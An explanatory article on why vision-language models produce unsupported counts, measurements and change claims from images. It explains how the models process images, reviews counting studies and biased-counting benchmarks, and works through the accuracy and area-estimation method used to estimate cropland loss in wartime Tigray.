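# Invented Counts, Measurements and Changes in Vision-Language Models' Image Analysis

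## What a fabricated number from an image is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a satellite photograph of a port and ask how many ships lie at anchor, or give it two chest X-rays and ask whether the fluid around a lung has increased. The answer often includes exact figures, and the wording can be the same for figures the image supports and for those it does not. A fabricated claim is a specific number, position or change that the model presents as observed although the images it received do not support it.

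Such claims can be counts, measurements or changes over time. A count is a number of things, such as aircraft on an airfield or nodules in a lung scan. A measurement is a length, area, angle, distance or position, such as the area of flooded farmland in hectares or the diameter of a tumour in millimetres. A change over time is a difference between images of the same place or patient from different dates, such as a building that has appeared since last year or a fracture that has healed since the last X-ray.

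NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Loft Orbital already run a VLM, Google's Gemma 3, on the satellite YAM-9 to describe what its camera captures. However, *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reported only two live captures in orbit. The deputy director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) testified to Congress that automated tools for change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition do about 30% of the agency's basic analytic work (Markham, 2026). Those tools may not be VLMs, but NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes plans for reasoning and search features based on generative models.

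### How an image becomes text

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models (VLMs), describes three main parts of a VLM: a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model that produces the text, and a connection between them that lets the text depend on the image.

In the most common design, the encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into one row and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to produce a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Further layers update every vector with information from the others, so the vector for a grey patch can reflect that the patch belongs to a road. Researchers call the finished vectors visual tokens.

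*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Gemma 3. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patch vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 vectors for the whole image, one for each block of 56 by 56 pixels.

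Commercial models work the same way, with higher limits. In Claude models, one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input. Anthropic's software shrinks large images before the model receives them. For its newer models, it reduces an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449. OpenAI's developer guide gives a patch size of 32 by 32 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra can take an image at its original size if the image needs no more than 30,000 patches.

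Neither company's models read the metadata of an image file. In a satellite file, the metadata normally records how much ground one pixel covers, and in a medical scan it records the pixel spacing in millimetres. Without that information, the model has no scale unless the user types it in or the picture contains a scale bar or an object of known size, but it can still write "the lesion measures 14 mm".

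Next, a small network called the projector converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how the converted tokens then form a single sequence with the question's text tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. If the user supplies two images for comparison, the sequence grows longer, but this standard pipeline has no stage that lines up the two images and subtracts one from the other.

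From that sequence the language model produces its answer one token at a time. Write v for the visual tokens, q for the question and t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

p(answer | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂, v, q) × …

Suppose a model is asked how many cars are in a car park, and its answer so far reads "There are". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "40", "50" and "several". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so it chooses a number the same way it chooses any other word.

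A conventional program for counting cars draws a box around each one and returns the number of boxes. A program that measures a flood marks every flooded pixel, producing a segmentation mask, and multiplies the number of marked pixels by the ground area of one pixel. Neither program can produce its figure without the boxes or the mask, but a VLM can write "40" without either.

### Where the number comes from

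Models could learn to count even though their architecture does not require it, but their training does little to encourage it. Many visual encoders learn by matching web images to captions, and captions rarely depend on an exact number. *CountVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark for counting in video, cites earlier findings that CLIP, a widely used encoder of this type, fails to match pictures to captions of the form "a photo of N objects" even for small N, and that the counts it selects cluster on a few frequent values whatever the objects are.

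*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the most detailed look inside a model. Pang, Hou and colleagues trained a small VLM from scratch to count black stones in images of Go boards, with white stones as distractors. The language half of the model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but image training stopped at 49 stones. The researchers then tested the model on boards with up to 120 stones.

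The model answered perfectly on boards with up to 49 stones, but its accuracy was zero from 50 stones on. The correct count could still be recovered from the vectors for the image patches. A simple classifier, trained only on boards with 49 stones or fewer, could tell from each patch's vector whether the patch held a black stone, and adding up its outputs gave the true total up to 120. The model's stated answers instead clustered at 49 (the largest number in the visual training) or at small numbers like 5 and 6, or were blank.

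When the same team masked the vectors of one to five stones within the trained range, the answer fell by exactly the number masked. So the model's answers depended on the stones within that range but mostly did not a little beyond it. An answer of 49 for a board with 50 stones is off by 2% and would pass for an excellent estimate even if it did not depend on the stones.

Findings from a toy model on Go boards may not hold for satellite images, so Pang and colleagues repeated part of the work on Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open-weights model, using smaller boards with at most 20 stones. The classifier's recovered total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, but the model's stated answers diverged from that total above four stones and were close to random guessing above eight. The researchers interpret the wide scatter of wrong answers as guesswork, but a noisy estimate would also produce scatter,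 and this part of their evidence does not distinguish the two.

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, take a more favourable view. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of dots, for instance three and five, and copied internal values from the run on one picture into the run on the other. At certain places in the network, this switched the answer to the other picture's number, which is good evidence that the number came from the dots. They also found that the model gave exact answers for small sets and rough estimates for larger ones, much as people do at a glance. They object to using classifiers like the one above because, on such simple images, a classifier can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed anything, so its success proves little about the model. They were criticising earlier studies, but the objection also applies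 to the Go boards. It does not apply to the masking experiment, which changed the answer itself, though that experiment covered only the toy model.

The two studies are compatible, despite their titles. These models have some mechanism for counting that works for small numbers of clear objects, but they still produce a number outside that range. Newer models may have the same problem. In Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, a small test from June 2026, the model passed all 14 object-understanding tasks but only 3 of 10 counting tasks. Ten tasks are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their models' counts may be approximate and advise against relying on the models to interpret CT scans.

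A model's number can also come from an actual count. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes how Google's model can write and run short programs on an image it receives. When asked to count the fingers on a hand, it draws a numbered box on each finger before it answers. The model still chooses where the boxes go, and a misplaced box gives a wrong total, but a person can look at the boxes.

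### Measurement error, omission and fabrication

A satellite image shows a car park with 40 cars, and three models give different counts. The first gives 43. If it derived that number from the image, perhaps from the rough extent and density of the parked cars, the difference of three is a measurement error. The second gives 25 because it detected the vans and large cars but missed the small ones. This is omission, the failure to report objects that are there. The third gives 60, which is a fabrication because the model would have given the same number for a half-empty car park.

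A model that answers 40 for every car park will be right when there happen to be 40 cars. Its answer is still a fabrication in the sense that matters to a user, because it didn't come from the image and will be wrong for a car park with a different number of cars.

Fabrication is therefore not the same as hallucination, the usual term in the research literature. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in VLMs as text that is inconsistent with the image or with established knowledge of the world, and lists wrong object numbers and locations among its forms. Under that definition, 43 is a hallucination even though it came from the image, and the lucky 40 is not, because the definition depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how the model produced it.

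A single wrong answer seldom shows how the model produced it. A reply of 25 cars could come from missing some cars, estimating poorly or making up the number. To distinguish these, researchers change the image and check whether the answer changes. If they erase ten cars, an estimate should fall by roughly ten, a count that misses small cars should fall for the large ones among the ten, and a fabricated number should stay the same. *CounterCount* (2026) applies this idea to 554 pairs of original and altered images in which the altered image contradicts normal expectations. It keeps the counts small so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect the expectation than an inability to count. In a blunter version, the image-removal test, researchers ask the model the same question without an image.

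### How studies score the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. It means little without its chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve: 50% for yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, 25% for four equally likely options. A model that scores 30% on four options has gained five points over guessing from all its input, including the image. Accuracy also treats all wrong answers alike. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that question-answering tests in remote sensing usually mark each answer right or wrong, so wrong counts of 43 and 60 cars get the same mark. Studies of written captions mostly measure similarity to a reference text, so a wrong number may lower the score no more than any other wrong word.

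Mean relative error takes the size of the mistake into account. For each image, subtract the true value from the estimate, drop the sign and divide by the true value; then average over all images:

mean relative error = average of |estimate − true value| / true value

For the 40 cars, the relative error is 7.5% for an answer of 43, 37.5% for 25, 50% for 60 and zero for the invented 40. Relative error is also undefined when the true value is zero, so it can't be used when a model reports cars in an empty car park.

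A useful baseline for a model's counts is the score it could get by giving the same answer every time. Che and colleagues tested an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on pictures of one to ten black dots. It was exactly right 24% of the time, and its answers were off by 4.46 dots on average. If all ten counts were equally common, a program that always printed "5" would be right only 10% of the time but off by just 2.5 dots on average. LLaVA is exactly right more often than this program but has a much larger average error, so reporting only one of these figures would be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 76% of the time on the same kind of picture and within one dot 96% of the time, as expected of real but imprecise estimates.

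Measuring commission and omission errors requires the model to report where each object is. A commission error is a report of an object or change that is not there, and the commission rate is the number of false reports divided by all reports. The omission rate is the number of missed objects divided by all objects present. Suppose the car park holds 40 cars and a model places 43 marks, 36 of them on real cars. Seven marks are false, a commission error of about 16%, and the model misses four cars, an omission error of 10%. The total is off by only three because the four missed cars offset four of the false marks, and with five of each it would be exactly right.

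A model can make the same two errors when it reports changes between two images. Reporting a house as new when it appears in both images is an error of commission, and missing a new house is an error of omission.

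## How land-change maps are checked, with wartime cropland in Tigray as the example

Remote-sensing researchers have measured commission and omission errors in satellite maps for decades, and they have a standard way to estimate area reliably from a map that contains such errors. They used it in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, during the war of November 2020 to November 2022. About 80% of people there work in agriculture, and in early 2021 there were serious fears that farmers would be unable to plant. Fighting and blockades made ground surveys impractical, so Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues estimated the planted area from satellite images in *Satellite Data Shows Resilience of Tigrayan Farmers in Crop Cultivation* (2023). They did this mainly to give early warning of food shortages to the Famine Early Warning Systems Network of the US aid agency USAID.

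### The map

The researchers trained a neural network (a conventional classifier, not a VLM) to label every 10 by 10 metre pixel as cropland or not. For each pixel, the network received a year of monthly readings in visible light, infrared and radar, along with elevation and slope. They trained it on about 100,000 labelled points around the world, about 5,000 of them in Tigray. They then mapped cropland for 2020 and 2021 and compared the maps to sort each pixel into one of four classes: planted in both years, planted in neither, planted only in 2021 (gained) or planted only in 2020 (lost). Training a network to recognise change directly would have required a large set of labelled changes, which did not exist.

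Fallow fields were a known problem because weeds can make them look planted. In August 2021, geographers from Ghent University and Mekelle University surveyed 161 fields in Tigray and found 34 of them fallow, including 20 with weeds or grass. Satellite readings for fallow and planted fields looked very similar over the year. Kerner's team suspected their maps overstated cropland, so they removed pixels whose greenness peaked far below the average for mapped cropland.

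On separate test points, the 2020 map was right 83% of the time and the 2021 map 84%. Counting the pixels in the "lost" class and multiplying by the area of one pixel would have carried every classification error into the total, so the team refused to do it. Their accuracy figures imply that the map showed roughly 360,000 hectares of lost cropland, while the team estimated the loss at 49,000 hectares. The larger figure would have looked plausible, because it was about a quarter of the cropland the map showed as planted in 2020, and studies of several other wars had found losses of 15–30%.

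### The sample

Kerner and colleagues based that estimate on a stratified random sample of 799 pixels, with the four map classes as strata: 404 from land planted in neither year, 131 from land planted in both, 134 from gains and 130 from losses. Real losses covered less than 1% of Tigray, so a simple random sample of 799 pixels would have contained only seven or eight of them. Taking 130 pixels from mapped losses let the team measure how often the map was wrong there.

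At least two people independently labelled each point by whether it contained active cropland in 2020 and whether it did in 2021. They examined monthly images with pixels of 3 to 5 metres, which show more detail than the images used to make the map. They looked for straight field edges, even colour, the dark brown of ploughed soil, greening and browning that matched the local crop calendar, and piles of harvested crops. If their labels differed, a group of experts discussed the point and agreed on one. The resulting labels were the reference data.

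Only about 8% of the area mapped as cropland loss, or about 29,000 of 360,000 hectares, was correctly mapped. Errors found in the sample added about 20,000 hectares of loss that had been mapped as other classes, bringing the estimated total to 49,000 ± 30,000 hectares (95% confidence interval). The estimated gain was 115,000 ± 45,000 hectares, compared with about 330,000 on the map.

The team estimated the total planted area at 1,132,000 ± 133,000 hectares in 2020 and 1,217,000 ± 132,000 in 2021. The apparent increase is well within the margins, so the data support calling the area "largely stable" but not saying that it grew. Adding the loss to the land planted in both years gives a different total for 2020, 1,212,000 hectares, though this difference is also within the margin.

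The intervals limit the conclusions that can be drawn about smaller areas. In the Western zone of Tigray, the estimated loss was 10,000 ± 19,000 hectares, which is compatible with no loss. The team also compared land within 5 km of recorded fighting with the rest of the region. Loss was 0–3% of the land near the fighting and 0–1% elsewhere. The team read this as a sign that losses may have been slightly more concentrated near the fighting, but the ranges overlap and the data are also compatible with no difference.

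### The calculation

The team followed *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, a guide by Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014). A newer protocol from the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), recommends the same approach. It describes a map without an accuracy assessment as "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis" and advises mapmakers to reserve at least 30% of their budget for checking. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) write in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* that maps have become easier to produce and that many now appear without adequate validation.

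In an invented example of the calculation, a region covers 1,000,000 hectares and a map shows 20,000 of them as changed. Reviewers label 100 random points from the land mapped as changed and find real change at 80. They label 500 points from the land mapped as unchanged and find change at 5.

The first step is to build an error matrix, a table that crosses the map's classes with the reference classes. Each cell holds a share of the region's area. Write Wᵢ for the share of the region that the map puts in class i, nᵢ for the number of points sampled there, and nᵢⱼ for how many of those points the reviewers put in class j. The estimated share of the region with map class i and reference class j is

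pᵢⱼ = Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

For land that the map correctly shows as changed, this is 0.02 × 80/100 = 0.016, or 1.6% of the region. The full matrix is:

| | Really changed | Really unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as changed | 1.60% | 0.40% | 2.00% |
| Mapped as unchanged | 0.98% | 97.02% | 98.00% |
| Total | 2.58% | 97.42% | 100% |

Three accuracy measures come from this table:

user's accuracy of a class = correctly mapped area / area mapped as that class

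producer's accuracy of a class = correctly mapped area / true area of that class

overall accuracy = sum of the correctly mapped areas of all classes

For someone using the map, user's accuracy is the likelihood that a change it shows is real. For the changed class it is 1.60/2.00, or 80%, so the commission error is 20%. Producer's accuracy is the share of real change that the map shows. It is 1.60/2.58, or 62%, so 38% of the real change is missing from the map. Machine-learning researchers call these measures precision and recall, respectively.

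Skipping the weighting by area gives a very different answer. The reviewers found 85 changed points, and the map had 80 of them right, which looks like a producer's accuracy of 94%. But each point in the changed class stands for 200 hectares, and each in the unchanged class for 1,960. The five missed points therefore represent 9,800 hectares, more than half as much as the 16,000 hectares of change that the map got right.

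The estimated area of change is the total of the "really changed" column multiplied by the area of the region, A. For any class k, Olofsson and colleagues write this as

area of k = A × Σᵢ (Wᵢ × nᵢₖ / nᵢ)

where Σᵢ means adding up over all map classes. In the example this is 1,000,000 × (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 25,800 hectares. The pixel count gives 20,000, because it includes 4,000 hectares of false change and leaves out 9,800 hectares of missed change.

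The estimate comes from a sample, so it has a standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from one random sample to another. With fᵢ = nᵢₖ / nᵢ, the fraction of points in map class i that the reviewers assigned to class k, it is

standard error = A × √( Σᵢ Wᵢ² × fᵢ × (1 − fᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1) )

The standard error is about 4,440 hectares. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 25,800 ± 8,700 hectares. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the five missed points. If the reviewers had found one more or one fewer, the estimate would have changed by 1,960 hectares. The producer's accuracy of 62% depends on the same five points and has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

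The interval runs from 17,100 to 34,500 hectares. It includes the pixel count of 20,000, so the sample in this invented example is too small to show that the pixel count is wrong. A pixel count has no sampling error but has a bias of unknown size. The sample removes that bias but adds a margin of error, which can be calculated. In Tigray, by contrast, the mapped loss of 360,000 hectares was far above the interval's upper limit of 79,000.

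Wrongly mapped areas and missed areas can cancel out in the total, as the marks in the car park did, and the only way to tell is to check the map against a reference sample. Tyukavina and colleagues say that model confidence scores can't replace this check because they measure only how well a model reproduces its training data.

The area estimate uses the map only to define the strata, so a poor map widens the confidence interval but does not bias the estimate. That is why the Tigray team could get a usable figure from a class that was 92% wrong. The same arithmetic can correct a VLM's total if someone can check a random sample of its individual detections.

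More points would narrow the interval. Olofsson and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 points for each rare change class, with the rest divided among the stable classes in proportion to their area. For a hypothetical forest map with four classes, they calculate that 641 points would give a standard error of one percentage point for overall accuracy.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

In the invented example, overall accuracy is 1.60% + 97.02%, or 98.6%. A map marked "no change" everywhere would be right for the 97.4% of the land that did not change, so it would score 1.2 points lower. The Tigray change map had an overall accuracy of 77%, while a map marked "never planted" everywhere would have scored about 75%.

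Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, tested 11 public maps in eight countries. In Mali, the map with the highest overall accuracy, about 97%, labelled every reference point as non-cropland. Its accuracy was high because only about 2% of the points were cropland.

Researchers introduced the kappa coefficient partly to deal with this problem. It subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance:

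kappa = (overall accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is 95.5% and kappa is 0.69, while the blank map gets a kappa of zero. Kappa therefore exposes the blank map, but both guides advise against using it and cite a critique by Pontius and Millones (2011). The formula calculates chance agreement as if the map's labels had been placed at random in their actual proportions, which is not how maps are made. The result is also no longer the probability that a pixel is correct. The guides add that kappa is redundant because it closely follows overall accuracy, but that objection is weak when change is rare, as the blank map shows. The better reason to drop kappa is that producer's accuracy, which is 0% for the blank map, exposes the failure just as clearly and also identifies the error as omission.

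### Where false change comes from

Two images of the same place differ in many ways even if nothing on the ground has changed. If one image is shifted slightly relative to the other, the edge of a roof in the first lies over bare ground in the second. Methods that subtract one image from the other then report false change around the edges of objects, as *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) explains. A tall building seen from the side also appears to lean, and it leans differently when the satellite passes on another track. *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (2026) lists this displacement among the difficulties for detection methods, along with seasonal vegetation, soil moisture and the angle of the sun.

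Seasonal differences are a problem even for recent specialised models. *Next-Frequency Autoregressive Modeling for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) reports that several methods marked ordinary background variation as change in suburban image pairs with strong seasonal differences. To study the effect of light and weather, *FAF-CD* (2026) altered the brightness, colour, haze or shadows of only one image in each pair. These alterations don't change anything on the ground, so any additional change that a method reports is false.

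Clouds hide the ground, and thin cloud or haze alters its apparent colour. *A Bayesian Change Point Model for Detecting Land Cover Changes* (Glanz, Huang and colleagues, 2015) studied the Xingu basin in the Amazon using only images from May to September, because the wet season left too many gaps. The Tigray team used the least cloudy reading from each 30-day window. Photographs taken on the ground have similar problems. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a study of VLMs, lists many differences that must not count as physical change, including parked cars, bare trees and a moved camera.

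Some changes on a map are false only under certain definitions. A clear-cut plantation has changed if "forest" means land with tree cover, but not if it means land used for forestry. A flood or a seasonal fire is a real event but not a lasting change of land cover. Tyukavina and colleagues warn that maps produced in near real time can show such events as land-cover change without explaining that they are temporary.

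Comparing two finished maps adds errors of its own. Suppose each map is wrong for 20% of pixels and the errors are independent. An unchanged pixel will appear to change whenever exactly one map is wrong, so the comparison would show false change across 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the unchanged land.

The two Tigray maps were wrong for 17% and 16% of test points, so independent errors would have produced false change on about 28% of the land. The change map showed gain or loss on only about 13%, probably because the two maps often had the same error in the same place, and these errors cancelled out. Real change covered about 3% of the region, so most of the change on the map was still false. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend mapping change separately where possible instead of deriving it from two yearly maps.

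### When the reference labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the reference labels as correct, but the labels always contain some errors. Tyukavina and colleagues cite Powell and colleagues (2004), whose expert interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases. Interpreters in Pengra and colleagues (2020) agreed on 88% of labels overall but on only 46% for disturbed land, the class closest to what researchers look for in a change study.

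Even a low error rate can swamp a rare class. If a class covers a true share s of the region and reviewers label a fraction a of points correctly, whatever the class, the share they will find is

estimated share = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

If the true share is 20% and 95% of the labels are correct, the estimate is 23%. If the true share is 0.5% and 80% of the labels are correct, the estimate is 20.3%, about 40 times the true share, because 20% of the very large unchanged area is wrongly labeled as the rare class. Tyukavina and colleagues take both results from work by Foody and present the second as a deliberately extreme case.

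Much smaller errors would distort the estimate in the invented example. If reviewers mistakenly see change at 1% of unchanged points, they will find about five "changes" among the 500 points in the unchanged class, even if the map missed nothing. Those mistakes would raise the estimate from the correct 16,000 hectares to 25,800, and the map's apparent omission error from zero to 38%.

A larger sample does not help, because the same bias affects every new point. In simulations by Radoux and Bogaert (2020), which the protocol describes, 100 reference points with 99% correct labels gave a better estimate of overall accuracy than 10,000 points with 95% correct labels. In the same work, a one-pixel uncertainty in location made a map with a true accuracy of 93% look 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

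Mismatched dates can also cause errors. If a map covers the years 2000 to 2010 and the reviewers use an image from 2011, they may count a forest cleared between 2010 and 2011 as a change that the map missed. Olofsson and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to date each change as precisely as the images allow.

Reference errors usually make a map look less accurate than it is, but they make it look more accurate if they tend to match the map's own errors. This can happen when the same people label both the training data and the reference points, or when reviewers can see the map's labels. Radoux and Bogaert simulated several maps with accuracies from 80% to 93% and gave each one a reference set that shared half its errors with that map. Each map ranked first when scored against its own reference set, even when another map was up to 13 points more accurate. Reviewers should therefore label points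 without seeing the map, and they should discuss disagreements, as the Tigray reviewers did.

The Tigray labels also came from satellite images, and the most likely labelling mistake would favour the study's conclusion. A reviewer who mistakes a weedy fallow field for a planted one in 2021 records no loss there. Kerner and colleagues acknowledge that their low estimate may partly reflect the difficulty of telling such fields apart. They also cite Nyssen and colleagues (2023), whose work included interviews on the ground. That study also found that most farmers had managed to plant, which supports the finding that planting was largely stable but does little to establish whether the loss was 49,000 hectares or twice that.

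## Counting in everyday photographs, where expectation can override the picture

Reliable labels are far easier to get for a photograph of a dog than for one of a weedy field in Tigray, because anyone can count a dog's legs. Researchers have therefore used pictures of familiar things to isolate one cause of invented counts, the model's tendency to give the usual number for an object rather than the number shown. A picture of a dog with five legs can reveal this error, but an ordinary photograph can't, because "4" is right for nearly every dog.

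### Extra legs and extra stripes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered car and shoe logos (such as an Adidas logo with four stripes), national flags, the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess), and the grids of game boards. People reviewed the images and rejected unclear ones. The researchers then tested five models from the first half of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

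On 66 unaltered images, all five models answered every question correctly. On the test images, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of all their answers matched the familiar one. The 17% overstates how well they counted, because one of the seven topics it averages is yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where the models scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The average for the six counting topics alone is 11%. The models were right about 2% of the time on animal legs, 6% on logos, 9% on flags and 26% on chess pieces. For the animals, 94% of the wrong answers were the normal number of legs.

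Expectation can also come from the picture itself. For one topic, the researchers drew grids of cells containing dots or tally marks, and one cell in each grid broke the pattern. No model could have memorised these grids, yet accuracy was only 22%, and 56% of the wrong answers gave the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern.

Low accuracy doesn't prove that expectation is to blame, because an extra leg may be hard to see. To test this, Vo and colleagues removed the background from the images. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%, which is strong evidence that recognising the scene triggers the familiar answer. But the models were still poor at counting when expectation had less influence. Familiar answers fell by 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so about half of the answers that changed must have become other wrong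 answers.

The team also examined the internals of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. A simple classifier, trained on the output of the model's visual encoder, could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, which is chance level, and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected. Che and colleagues' objection to such classifiers applies here, and this classifier may also have detected traces of the editing that added the fifth leg. The full model was also only 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar number to bias the answer.

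### Have newer models improved?

*CounterCount* covers the most recent models. It tested 16, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from the summer of 2026, with reasoning turned off. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones. On the altered images, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual number, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. People scored 98.9% on normal images and 97.5% on altered ones, but these figures come from majority votes of 25 people per image, and individuals would probably do a little worse. Sonnet 5 had the best score of any model on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones.

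The models were more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when one had been added. They did so for 64–67% of images with something removed and 22–36% of images with something added.

The rise from 17% to 49.5% between the two studies doesn't measure progress, because many of the newer images contain more obvious changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. *SABRE* (2026) offers a better comparison because it ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on the 2025 test, reporting a score of 60.3%. That score combines counting and yes-or-no questions, but none of the five original models averaged above 30% on either kind, so the improvement is large.

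Some of the gain could come from training on similar pictures, since the test has been public since 2025. Such gains can be narrow. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count the legs of computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals raised accuracy on the altered animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

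Models of the same generation also differ a great deal. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included 100 pairs of normal and altered counting pictures. When given four answer options, GPT-5.4 fell from 90% on the normal pictures to 48% on the altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% and 79%. Gemini got about a fifth of the answers wrong on both sets, which looks more like ordinary miscounting than expectation overriding the picture. None of these tests covers a model released after September 2026.

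### What a yes-or-no question can show

Many benchmarks ask whether a stated number is correct, such as "Are there four dogs in the image?" A "yes" doesn't show what number the model would have given on its own, because the question supplied one. A "no" is even less informative, because if there are four dogs and the question asks about five, a model that would have counted three and a model that would have counted thirty both get full marks.

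Scores on such questions can therefore make a model look much better at counting than it is. Suppose half the questions state the true number and half state a false one. Suppose also that the model counts correctly half the time, and that when its count is wrong, it matches the false number in the question one time in five. The model will correctly answer "yes" to 50% of the true questions and "no" to 90% of the false ones. Its accuracy is 70%, although it counts correctly only half the time.

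A preference for one answer distorts the score further. *CounterCount* leaves out yes-or-no questions because VLMs tend to answer "yes". When Vo and colleagues asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the five models they tested scored 100% on original images and 25% on altered ones. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100% and 0%. The result does show that the models usually accept the familiar number when someone offers it, which matters if a user plans to have a model check a count. But only the open questions showed which number the models would have given themselves.

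The bias can also be in the opposite direction. One question in *CDH-Bench* was "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", and the correct answer was "yes" for the normal picture and "no" for the altered one. On the counting pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87% on normal pictures and 96% on altered ones. The altered pictures were probably not easier to count, but a tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern. When the questions had four answer options instead, the model scored 79% on altered pictures.

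### Misleading text and help from an object detector

*GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also uses yes-or-no questions. It tests whether an object detector, a conventional program that draws a box around each object, can improve a VLM's counts. It uses the *PhD* (2024) benchmark, which was adapted from an existing set of image questions with ChatGPT's help and checked by hand. The version used for *GroundCount* has 33,688 questions on 16,844 images, about objects, their attributes, positions and number, and the sentiment of the scene.

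The benchmark has four conditions. In the first, the model receives only a photograph and a question. The second adds plausible but potentially misleading text, and the third instead adds plainly false text. The fourth uses AI-generated images that defy common sense.

The researchers tested five small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large commercial ones. With the photograph alone, the models averaged 70% accuracy on counting questions, the same as the invented model that counts correctly half the time. Guessing would score 50% if true and false statements are equally common. Average accuracy was higher on questions about objects (85%), attributes (86%) and positions (78%). Only sentiment was lower, at 68%, and it is partly a matter of opinion. The table gives the accuracy on counting questions, in percent.

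| Model | Photograph only | With misleading text | With false text | With detector's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 74.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7 | 67.6 | 52.0 | 81.3 |
| R-4B | 73.7 | 69.4 | 44.2 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4 | 63.5 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0 | 54.0 | 41.3 | 62.5 |

False text lowered counting accuracy by 16 to 34 points and pushed three models below 50%, which suggests that they often followed the text rather than the photograph. In four of the five models, accuracy fell further on counting than on objects, attributes or positions. In the fifth, Molmo2, accuracy on attributes fell from 85% to 15%, twice as far as on counting, so the results don't quite support Chen and colleagues' claim that counting suffered more than any other kind of question.

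In the fourth condition, counting accuracy was surprisingly higher on the images that defy common sense (80–88%) than on real photographs. The researchers suspect this is because generated images have cleaner layouts. A scene can also defy common sense without containing an unexpected number of anything, so this condition may not test the same thing as a picture of a five-legged dog.

To help the models, the researchers ran the YOLOv13x detector on each photograph and discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.5. They assigned each remaining detection to one of nine regions of the picture and wrote it as a line of text, such as "person 2 upper-center: 0.93". They then added these lines to the question, so the VLM did not need retraining.

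Four models gained between 6.2 and 7.5 points, but InternVL3.5-1B lost 1.5. The list's format seems to have caused the loss, because leaving out the confidence scores raised this model's accuracy by 4.8 points, to about 67%, which is higher than its accuracy without help.

The detector alone scored 72.8%, higher than three of the five unaided models and higher than InternVL even when InternVL's prompt included the detector's list. Ovis2.5-2B with the list scored higher than either the model or the detector alone. The detector may have had an advantage because at least some of the photographs come from COCO, a public collection that developers often use to train detectors.

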